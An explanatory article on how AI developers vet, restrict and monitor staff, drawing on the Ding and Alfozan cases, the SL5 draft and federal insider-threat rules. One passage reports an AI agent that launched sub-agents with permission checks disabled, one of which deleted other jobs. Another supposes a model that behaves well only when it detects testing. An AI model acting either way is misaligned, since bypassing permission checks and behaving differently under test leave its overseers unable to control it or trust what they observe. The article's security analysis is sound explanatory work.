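# Employee monitoring and content filtering at AI developers

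## Insiders and what an AI developer has to protect

Employee monitoring is the recording and examination of what people do at work, including the files they open, the doors they pass through and the messages they write. Content filtering is the use of software to automatically block, delay or hold messages because of what they contain. Many employers do some of both, but the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, have unusually strong reasons to. They hold information that foreign governments, competitors and journalists want, and many of their staff can reach some of it in their normal work. They also have an unusual reason for restraint. If one of their systems is dangerous, employees will probably be the first to know, and the public may depend on those employees being willing to speak up.

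An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including engineers, contractors and cleaners. Insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm through malice, carelessness or coercion. Insider threat is the part of that risk that comes from people who intend harm. An engineer who tends to leave laptops on trains poses an insider risk but not an insider threat, and a company that confuses the two will end up treating careless staff as if they meant harm.

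### Five kinds of case

Cases in which information leaves an AI company through an insider fall roughly into five kinds:

1. Espionage. An insider passes information to a foreign government, for money, out of loyalty or under pressure. In 2022 a US court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried, prosecutors said he had handed over private data tied to critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars.
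2. Theft for a new employer. An insider changes jobs, or starts a company, and takes files along. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims of this sort, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued an engineer who had left it for OpenAI.
3. A leak to the press.
4. Carelessness, such as a confidential file on a personal account or a conversation in a café.
5. A report of danger to an authority, such as a regulator.

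The kinds overlap more than they appear to in the list. Suppose an engineer copies the result of a safety test to a personal account to reread at home over the weekend. The test showed that an unreleased model gives real help to someone attacking a power grid. At this point the engineer has only been careless. On Sunday the engineer, now alarmed, sends the file to a regulator, which makes it a report of danger. Two weeks later, having heard nothing back, the engineer also sends it to a reporter. In the spring the engineer joins a competitor with the file still in the account, and the old employer calls that theft. If a friendly stranger who turned out to work for a foreign intelligence service also got a copy, the case involves espionage too, though whether the engineer is guilty of it depends on what the engineer knew.

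All of this began when the engineer copied a file. A computer log would record a name, the file, the time and the destination, but not the purpose, which in this example the engineer had not yet formed. Much of the trouble with monitoring and filtering at AI companies comes from this missing information.

A leak is any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, whatever its motive and whether or not the law protects it. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. The engineer's message to the regulator could be both. Whether it belongs under insider risk depends on whose harm one counts. The report might stop the company from launching a product but spare the public a blackout. A security team whose job is to keep files inside the company has an obvious reason to count the harm to the company and overlook the harm to the public.

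### What there is to take

Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained AI model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide for companies and regulators, points out that this theft differs from other misuse because the developer has no control over a stolen copy. The thief can train away the safety measures, use the model for further AI research, or carry out large-scale attacks with it. A foreign state or rival company with enough computing power would gain most, but a criminal group could also gain if it could find the hardware.

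Stolen training methods and code are worth less than stolen weights at first but perhaps more a year later, since they help a competitor build the next model as well as the present one. They are also harder to guard than weights, which nobody can memorize. A researcher who changes jobs takes a great deal of know-how along, and logs don't record this loss.

The third asset, unreleased models, has no close equivalent in most industries. AI companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before its launch; Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public versions. Delaney and colleagues list two ways an insider could do damage with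 such a model without stealing it. The insider could use it on the spot, for a cyberattack or for work on a biological weapon, or could tamper with it, for instance by corrupting the data or code used to train its successor. The likely users therefore differ from those who want the training code, and include criminals, extremists and insiders acting alone.

AI developers also have to protect their plans, including partnerships under negotiation, launch dates and what executives have told particular governments. Rivals, investors, foreign ministries and reporters all want this information. It goes out of date quickly but can be very valuable while it is current, particularly for companies that, according to Mint in October 2026, expected to seek valuations above $1 trillion in their stock-market listings. Safety test results don't fit neatly into any one of these categories, since both competitors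 and regulators can learn from them what a model is capable of.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues use a framework from criminal investigation, in which an insider does serious harm only when means, motive and opportunity are all present. Means depends mostly on how much more the model would enable a person to do than a public one, and how easily that person could get around its refusals. To assess motive, they propose that companies report how they vet staff and their records of past security violations. Opportunity covers how many people have each level of access, how their actions are logged, what mechanisms stop them, and what defences exist against outsiders who trick staff into helping.

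Harm requires all three, so removing any one should prevent it. In practice, motive is the hardest to observe, and people's motives change after they are hired. Companies therefore put much of their effort into limiting opportunity, for which they have three quite different measures.

Access control uses rules or devices to limit who may see, copy, change or enter something. Activity monitoring means recording and examining what staff do on company systems, including what they write. Content filtering blocks material based on what it contains. In the example of the safety test, access control might have kept the result from everyone outside the team that ran it. Activity monitoring would have recorded that the result was copied to a personal account and perhaps alerted someone. A content filter could have stopped the engineer from sending the result by company email, whether to the reporter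 or to the regulator.

Access limits, monitoring and filters all have drawbacks. Access limits slow down honest employees who need the restricted files. Monitoring prevents harm only if someone reads the alert in time, and it collects a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. A filter acts on a message before anyone has asked the sender what it is for.

Outsiders see little of how companies combine these measures. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies describe their insider defences to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public description could show a malicious insider how to get around them. The advice is sensible, but it leaves court cases as one of the few public sources of detail. Two cases from San Francisco are especially instructive.

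### Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national also known as Leon Ding, as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 files of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to a Justice Department release, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*, reproduced by EIN Presswire. The files described the chips on which Google trains large AI models (including its own Tensor Processing Units), the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Prosecutors listed no model weights among the secrets, which concerned how to build the supercomputer that produces them.

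Around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and was running it while still employed by Google. In his application to a Chinese government-sponsored talent programme, he promised to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level.

Google evidently did not stop the uploads as they happened. They went on for a year, Ding kept his job, and in December 2023, shortly before he left, he downloaded the material to his own computer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A grand jury indicted him in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 prosecutors obtained a wider indictment on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

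On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria found too little evidence of that and threw out all seven espionage counts (Hals, *La condamnation d'un ancien ingénieur de Google pour vol de secrets*). The theft convictions stood. In the ruling, the judge called Ding's thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026).

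On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Business Today reports a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

Prosecutors presented the case as espionage, but in law it ended as theft for the thief's own new venture. The January verdict is not proof that China's government ran a spy inside Google, because the judge overturned that part of it. The distinction hardly matters for Google's security, since the same files left the network either way. Even a feeble and disorganised thief had a year to take them, which raises concern about what a competent one could do.

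### Abdulrahman Alfozan

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to the one charge against him and has not been tried. He is presumed innocent, and most of the public information about the events comes from prosecutors.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company determined that the device had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Staff found it during a routine check, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which drew on the Financial Times.

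The company then used its own AI models to study the device and trace where it came from, and came to suspect one employee, Alfozan. Security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it or join meetings there. Prosecutors allege that on 5 October he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. Citing the complaint, Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, reports that security staff found his bag unattended in another room the same day, with his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder inside. OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

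Prosecutors also point to questions he allegedly put to AI tools beforehand. On Codex, an OpenAI product he used at work, he asked about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives were, and about the company's dealings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Someone using his wife's account on a chatbot asked how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card. Software set to look for such questions might have flagged the ones on Codex. But asking where a meeting is taking place is not suspicious in itself, since most engineers who ask are trying to find the meeting.

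His motive is disputed. In October prosecutors said he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who urged him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom, and that he held a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. In a filing quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, they wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, and that his conduct was criminal in any case. His lawyers said the couple bought their tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, and that he was weeks away from US citizenship, according to Ortutay and Marcelo (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*. The lawyers have described him as an over-curious tinkerer.

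Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October. The indictment of 27 October contains a single count, interception of oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. It includes no charge of espionage or trade-secret theft. On 17 November Judge Chhabria, who had presided over Ding's case, set the trial for 20 January 2027. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Chhabria said he was worried the defence was not getting all the evidence it should.

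The prosecution first told the court that it was not aware of any evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Days later, on 23 November, it filed a longer account, which The Straits Times described in *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). According to that account, investigators had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many touching on what "may be trade secrets". He had sorted the files by date, had AI transcripts of some, and appeared to have uploaded at least some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership. Tse still ordered his release the next day, on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story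 that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The defence plans to ask for a later trial date.

If the filing is right, the routine check was less successful than it first appeared. Staff found the recorder within about two days of its installation, but the recordings run through September, so somebody had been recording for weeks before that device was installed. OpenAI has said it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That may well be true, but it is limited reassurance because the alleged target was conversations, which controls on files don't protect.

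### What companies tell their staff

OpenAI was warning employees about spies even before the arrest. In one training scenario, which Mint relayed from people familiar with the sessions, a spy regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground and makes small talk with an OpenAI parent about work. Other warnings cover offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés and seduction. Trainers tell a story about a foreign intelligence service that sent a blonde woman with champagne to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then a redhead, then a young man. Employees are also told not to display the company logo outside the office, to use a laptop privacy screen on public transport, and to wipe the whiteboard after every meeting in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. Anthropic and Google have given employees similar warnings.

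This kind of training is for employees who do not want to help a spy but might do so without noticing. It is cheap and probably useful, though nobody has published a measurement of its effect at an AI company. It does little to stop someone who has already decided to steal. Aviv Nahum, whose company Above Security sells software for detecting insider risk, told the Wall Street Journal that the usual approach is to verify who a person is and then trust what they do, which misses threats that develop over time. Nahum has a commercial interest in this claim, but Ding's case fits it. Ding had been at Google for three years before he started copying, so a check at hiring could not have detected the theft.

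## Vetting and access controls

A check at hiring covers only a person's past, so a company that worries about what employees may do later has to limit what they can access. Most start with role-based permissions, where an administrator assigns rights to a job instead of a named person. An engineer who runs the service that customers use might be allowed to restart it but not to copy the model behind it. When that engineer changes teams, the company should remove the old rights. Companies often forget to do this, and long-serving employees can end up with far more access than their jobs require.

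Need-to-know is a stricter rule that requires even someone with the right role to have a current reason to see a particular file. Compartmentation divides the work so that each person sees only the part they need. Some AI companies call this tenting. People inside a tent are allowed to discuss the project with each other, but a colleague at the next desk might not know it exists.

These measures reduce the number of people whose honesty the company depends on. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that RAND, an American research institute, made this a priority in its 2024 report on securing model weights. It adds that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

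### One request for model weights

Suppose an engineer needs to move the weights of a new model from storage to the computers that will run it for customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document from August, lists ten controls on such access, which a security blogger went through in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose a more demanding set, meant to hold off the best-equipped foreign states. Together they give roughly this sequence:

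1. The engineer signs in with a hardware security key, a small device that is much harder to steal from a distance than a password. The system checks that the company has authorised the laptop and that the request comes from an approved location. Anthropic makes privileged cloud accounts sign in again every hour, so a laptop that someone leaves open at lunch soon stops being useful.
2. The system looks up the engineer's role and project. Someone who works on a different model gets a refusal here.
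3. A second authorised person examines the request and approves or rejects it. In the SL5 draft, at least one of the two must be a custodian, a person with the highest level of vetting. The company can enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic key, so that neither person can unlock the weights alone.
4. The computer checks the program that will handle the weights against a list of approved software and refuses to run anything else. Under the SL5 draft, machines with direct access to weights sit in a separate "weight enclave", where nobody may write and run code on the spot. Every program has to pass testing and receive a digital signature first. The engineer's own script won't run, however harmless it is.
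5. The weights go to an approved storage location, over a connection with a ceiling on outbound traffic. If a transfer out of the enclave would exceed the ceiling, the SL5 draft has staff carry the weights on encrypted drives.
6. Central monitoring software records the request and compares it with normal activity.

The ceiling on outbound traffic works against weight theft because weights are so large. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief could copy them out over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. With a ceiling of one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days of continuous copying, which gives the developer a fair chance of noticing. But a twenty-page description of how to train the model would still take only about a second to copy. Ding took about a thousand files over a year, which would probably have stayed under any ceiling that let Google's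 staff do their jobs.

Approval by two people has a different weakness, since it depends on the second person paying attention. Someone who approves many routine requests is unlikely to study each one closely. The two people can also conspire. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security catalogue Thiergart and colleagues build on, suggests rotating the pairs to make this harder. The method works best when requests are rare, which is a good reason to reserve it for model weights and the keys that protect them.

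Outsiders cannot tell how well Anthropic's ten controls work. The company redacted caveats on six of them and did not say which six (ai.rud.is).

### What OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic do

OpenAI, where some staff had earlier warned of weak security, now closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, according to a November 2026 Financial Times investigation summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. The company has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Alfozan nevertheless allegedly entered an executive conference room without authorisation.

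Walls also do little to protect files that an engineer can open from any desk. OpenAI's engineers have long worked from a shared code repository. This lets them trace a fault through the code without repeatedly asking for permission, but it also makes the code harder to protect. The company can lock folders within a shared repository, so the protection depends on how many it locks and for whom.

Meta has gone furthest in restricting access to buildings. Its Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This should keep out curious people and most of those who want to record secretly, but it does not protect against someone who works in the lab.

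Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. All of these descriptions come from the companies or from people familiar with their plans. They show what the companies have bought and whom they have hired, but not whether the measures work.

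### The insiders Anthropic does not claim to stop

Anthropic has been fairly frank about the limits of vetting and access controls. When it registered to sell shares in October 2026, it warned investors that bad actors could take jobs under false identities and that outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies about to sell shares list even hypothetical risks, so this warning alone is weak evidence that either has happened. But Anthropic also wrote that it had already been the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities", a passage that Constantin quotes.

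A larger gap in Anthropic's security policy is that its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), do not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In August 2026, it confirmed in the risk report that sophisticated insiders remained out of scope, along with states that use previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading AI developer had security strong enough to stop such attackers.

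Anthropic promises to stop ordinary criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but does not promise to stop a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. According to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy goes further in its recommendations for the industry, saying that AI developers should guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

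Anthropic also expects the risk of weight theft to grow, for two reasons. Its computing is spreading across providers with uneven security, and stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as the company makes it harder to extract a model's abilities through the normal service, for example by checking customers more closely.

Contractors are a weaker point than employees. About 50,000 people at outside firms rate and label the answers of Anthropic's models, and only those firms vet them. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic conceded that many of the firms had no screening that could stop even a low-level bad actor. Before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

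That month, contractors at a labelling firm exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models. For about two weeks, the key also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the information came from outside the company. The contractors did not get access to any model weights, but they could have misused the model without them.

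AI agents, models that carry out work by themselves, now need permissions of their own. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. The employee was authorized to use the cluster, and the agents inherited that access without its intended limits. Anthropic believes the incident was an accident and has since added blocks that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

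### Five levels of staff

The *SL5 Standard* starts from the idea that the more damage people could do, the more a company should need to trust them. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale from RAND's 2024 report. The imagined attacker has the equivalent of a thousand experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published the standard as version 0.1, a non-binding draft. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, though Thiergart and colleagues say that contributing does not mean endorsing.

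The draft sorts every position, from ordinary office work to looking after the weights, into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5:

| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A long disclosure form and baseline checks; a new check every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality; an acknowledgement of monitoring |
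| SenL-3 | The same form, with deeper checks | More intensive | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and with referees | More intensive again | Also to follow two-person approval and give notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews; a new check every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of everything done in compartmented systems | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

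The disclosure form is modeled on Standard Form 86, the detailed personal history form that applicants for US government security clearances fill out. But a private company can check the answers only against sources it can legally use.

SenL-5 also allows people to enter the rooms that house the protected network without an escort. Everyone below that level, including people at SenL-4, needs one. The draft calls these rooms Red Zones and models them on the US government's rooms for secret intelligence. Red Zones have no windows unless a safety code requires one, no wireless devices, soundproof walls and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside.

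At SenL-3 and above, Ding would have had to report his contacts with Chinese companies and would have faced limits on running one while he worked for Google. A thief can lie on a form, but the lie is itself a reason to dismiss him and is often easier to prove than the theft.

The scheme poses a more troubling risk to employees who raise concerns. NIST's guidance, which the draft reproduces, advises insider-threat teams to use personnel records because some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behaviour and conflict with colleagues. A safety researcher who has spent three months arguing with managers about a launch would show the same pattern. NIST warns that using these records raises privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers, but this helps only if the lawyers ask what the argument was about.

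Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited and do not claim that these levels would be enough. They leave open whether adequate vetting requires government help.

### Borrowing the government's clearances

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues proposed adapting US security clearances for staff who handle model weights, unreleased research and similar material. An ordinary commercial check typically covers criminal records and past employment. A clearance investigation also looks at a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug and alcohol use, mental health treatment and social media. It can involve fingerprints and a polygraph, and lying to investigators can have legal consequences beyond losing the job.

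The government could vet AI researchers in sensitive roles by extending the existing clearance process to them, or by running a narrower investigation, for instance into links with foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. Either way, it would repeat the checks periodically and when a researcher's access changed.

The main argument for government help with vetting is that private companies lack the necessary information. A recruiter cannot find out that an applicant's former business partner works for a foreign intelligence service, but the FBI might know. North Korean operatives have also obtained remote technology jobs in the United States with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. A careful identity check would probably catch most of those cases at a fraction of the cost of government vetting.

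Gekker and colleagues also cite Ding as an engineer convicted of stealing secrets for China's benefit. The judge has since thrown out the espionage counts, so the case is better evidence for repeated checks than for counterintelligence files.

They acknowledge that overly strict personnel security can slow research, create single points of failure and make a company less attractive to talented people. For example, if a company has three cleared custodians and two of them are ill, nobody can complete a two-person approval until one recovers. An employee who knows that investigators will ask about mental health treatment also has a reason to avoid treatment, which is bad for the employee and does not make the company any safer. Clearances also fail sometimes, as with Aldrich Ames, who held one while spying for Moscow from inside the CIA.

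The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted were lukewarm about the proposal, ranking it tenth for cost-effectiveness and leaving it out of their ten most important measures. Timing is also a difficulty, because the SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, while Gekker and colleagues estimate that it will take at least five years and active support from national security agencies.

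### Foreign staff and export controls

Some access limits depend on an employee's nationality. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A conversation about controlled technology in San Francisco can be a deemed export to China if someone in the room is a Chinese national on a work visa. Permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons for this purpose.

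AI developers have trouble knowing which of their assets the rule covers. It clearly covers source code and technical information on the government's control list. A January 2025 rule extended controls to model weights, but the Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing it, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a model's answers can also be covered. If a tester asks an unreleased model for help with a chemical weapon and gets a good answer, that answer may itself be controlled technology, in which case the test has released it to the tester.

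In June 2026 the government went further and restricted access to the models themselves. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

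For two weeks, some of the people who had built these models could not lawfully use them without a licence. Mayer Brown's lawyers called the order unprecedented. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The June letters applied only to Anthropic's models, but the department could send similar letters to other companies.

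Restrictions on foreign nationals' access could affect much of the AI workforce. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology count cited by Just Security. Companies in other industries manage such restrictions with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled material and under what conditions. Most employees don't need a licence, but the company may have to apply for one for each employee who does, and keep that person away from the material while the application is pending. There are exceptions for nationals of some partner countries, but no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. Under the separate rules for weapons technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

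Discrimination law limits how employers can use citizenship and national origin in vetting. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to favour citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents in hiring or firing, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin and also protects workers on temporary visas.

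A cautious manager who puts only Americans on a project to comply with export law may break discrimination law. For example, export law treats an engineer who was born in Shanghai but is now a permanent resident like a citizen. It gives the company no reason to keep her off the project, and doing so because of her birthplace would probably break Title VII. If another engineer born in Shanghai is on a work visa, the company may have to keep him away from a controlled file until a licence arrives, but it cannot use that as an excuse to bar him from everything else or treat him as a suspected spy.

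Just Security recommends judging people by their conduct and contacts, such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business there, and vetting people with more access more closely. Most staff would get a simple check against official lists. People who test unreleased models for weapons knowledge would get a closer review, and the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the closest.

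This is much better than a rule based on passports, but an engineer whose parents live in Shenzhen will still have more to explain than one whose parents live in Ohio, even if both are equally loyal.

In California, an employer that uses an outside firm to investigate someone's character must by law disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, since a company should not give a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. One proposed remedy is for the government to keep the file and send the company only a recommendation. But investigators sometimes confuse two people with the same name, and the person investigated could not correct such a mistake without seeing the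 file.

### What closed doors cost

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that strict access controls slow work down. They keep each weight enclave inside a single facility and cap its outbound traffic, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They also ban writing code inside the enclave, but researchers can try out new code elsewhere on the protected network, in confined environments with limited privileges.

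Secrecy between colleagues is harder to work around. Suppose a team on a restricted project (a "tent") finds that a new model sometimes behaves well only when it appears to recognise a test. A researcher outside the team has spent a year studying this behaviour and would know at once that the finding is serious, but need-to-know rules keep it from her. The people who do know have a launch date to meet. If one of them reports the problem to a regulator, the company can quickly work out who it was, since only six people had seen the result.

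Unrestricted internal access also burdens staff, because a company that allows it has to rely on detecting misuse, and for that it has to monitor everyone. If an engineer cannot copy the model weights, the security team has much less reason to read her messages. For many employees, restricted access is less intrusive than monitoring.

Restricting access to model weights hinders staff less than restricting access to knowledge. Hardly anyone needs a copy of the weights to judge whether a model is dangerous, because they can query the model and read the test results. A company loses little by putting the weights behind two-person approval and a traffic limit while leaving safety findings open to most of its researchers. Training methods are harder to restrict because researchers have to share them to do their jobs.

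## Monitoring what staff do and write

A company that can't block access to its training methods can still track who uses them and how. Activity monitoring ranges from a list of logins that nobody reads to a live view of an employee's screen. These arrangements differ in what the company records, when someone examines it, and why.

Each kind of record picks up more than the company needs for security:

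| Record | What it shows a security team | What else it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and door badges | Who was where, and when | Working hours, absences, who takes long lunches |
| File access | Who opened, copied or printed a file | What a researcher is curious about |
| Messages | What someone told whom | Complaints about managers, jokes, health news |
| Keystrokes | Everything typed | Passwords, and messages the writer deleted before sending |
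| Screens | Everything displayed | Other people's messages, bank statements |
| Prompts to AI assistants | What someone wanted to know or do | Half-formed worries and plans |

Prompts are the newest of these records, and perhaps the most revealing. People ask an AI assistant questions they would not ask a colleague, and they tend to explain themselves in full sentences. Prosecutors in the Alfozan case rely partly on questions he allegedly typed into OpenAI's Codex. An engineer worried about a safety test might ask the same assistant which regulator handles such concerns.

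A company can have software check the records continuously, have an analyst look only when an alert comes in, or leave everything in storage until something goes wrong. Even if two email archives hold the same emails, one that nobody opens until after a theft intrudes much less on most employees than one that software scans every day.

Purpose is the hardest of the three for employees to check. The recording software on a laptop looks the same whether the company wants to catch thieves, find out who talked to a reporter, measure productivity or train an AI model.

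### From a recorded event to a decision about a person

AI companies have published little about what happens after their software records something. The US government has published much more, above all in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), a handbook for federal agencies that handle classified information. The guide's procedure would go roughly as follows.

If a researcher copies 300 files to an external drive, the computer records her name, the files, the drive and the time. The guide lists about two dozen kinds of events worth recording, including printing, changes to access rights and attempts to turn off logging.

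Most recorded events don't produce an alert, because an event must first match a trigger, a set of conditions that the security team wrote in advance. A trigger might require that someone copy more than 200 files to a removable drive outside working hours. A researcher who copied 150 files would not produce an alert. Whoever chooses the threshold therefore has a large say in which employees come under suspicion.

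An analyst then does triage, checking with the help of personnel records whether the alert is what it appears to be. The task force says that job titles, locations and leaving dates can explain something that only looks odd. The researcher may be giving a talk abroad on Saturday, or she may have resigned on Wednesday. But the guide's list of useful personnel records also includes performance reviews, garnished wages, substance abuse and mental health records, and equal opportunity complaints. A discrimination complaint isn't evidence of theft, but it can make someone look disgruntled, as can a long argument with managers.

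If triage doesn't settle the matter, the analyst opens a case. Investigators make a preliminary inquiry, record what they did, and may interview the researcher, whom nobody has yet asked why she copied the files. Under the guide's sample warning for such interviews, taking part is voluntary and the agency won't discipline employees solely for refusing to answer, though it may consider their silence.

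Finally, the insider-threat office (agencies call it a "hub") decides whether to close her case or refer it to the security department, human resources, an employee assistance programme, the inspector general or the police. If there is any sign that classified information is going to a foreign power, the agency must tell the FBI immediately.

In theory, each step lets someone correct mistakes made in the previous one, which works best if different people handle each step. In a company, the same five people could write the triggers, read the messages, interview the researcher and recommend her dismissal, and no federal handbook would prevent this.

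### The government's programme for classified systems

President Barack Obama set up the federal programme with Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011. The order, which opens the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), required every agency that uses classified networks to run a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats, and to report each year on its compliance. It also created the task force, led by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, to write minimum standards binding the whole executive branch.

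Those standards came in 2012, together with the *National Insider Threat Policy*. The policy defines insider threat more broadly than usual, to include people who do harm "unwittingly", for example by losing a laptop.

Under the standards, an agency must be able to monitor what users do on all its classified networks. It must combine this information with counterintelligence, security and personnel files so that one office can review everything. Every employee with a clearance signs an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor them on any of its networks, classified or not, and may use the results against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. A banner on the screen repeats the warning. Employees also get training within 30 days of starting and every year after, partly so that they recognise and report suspicious behaviour in each other.

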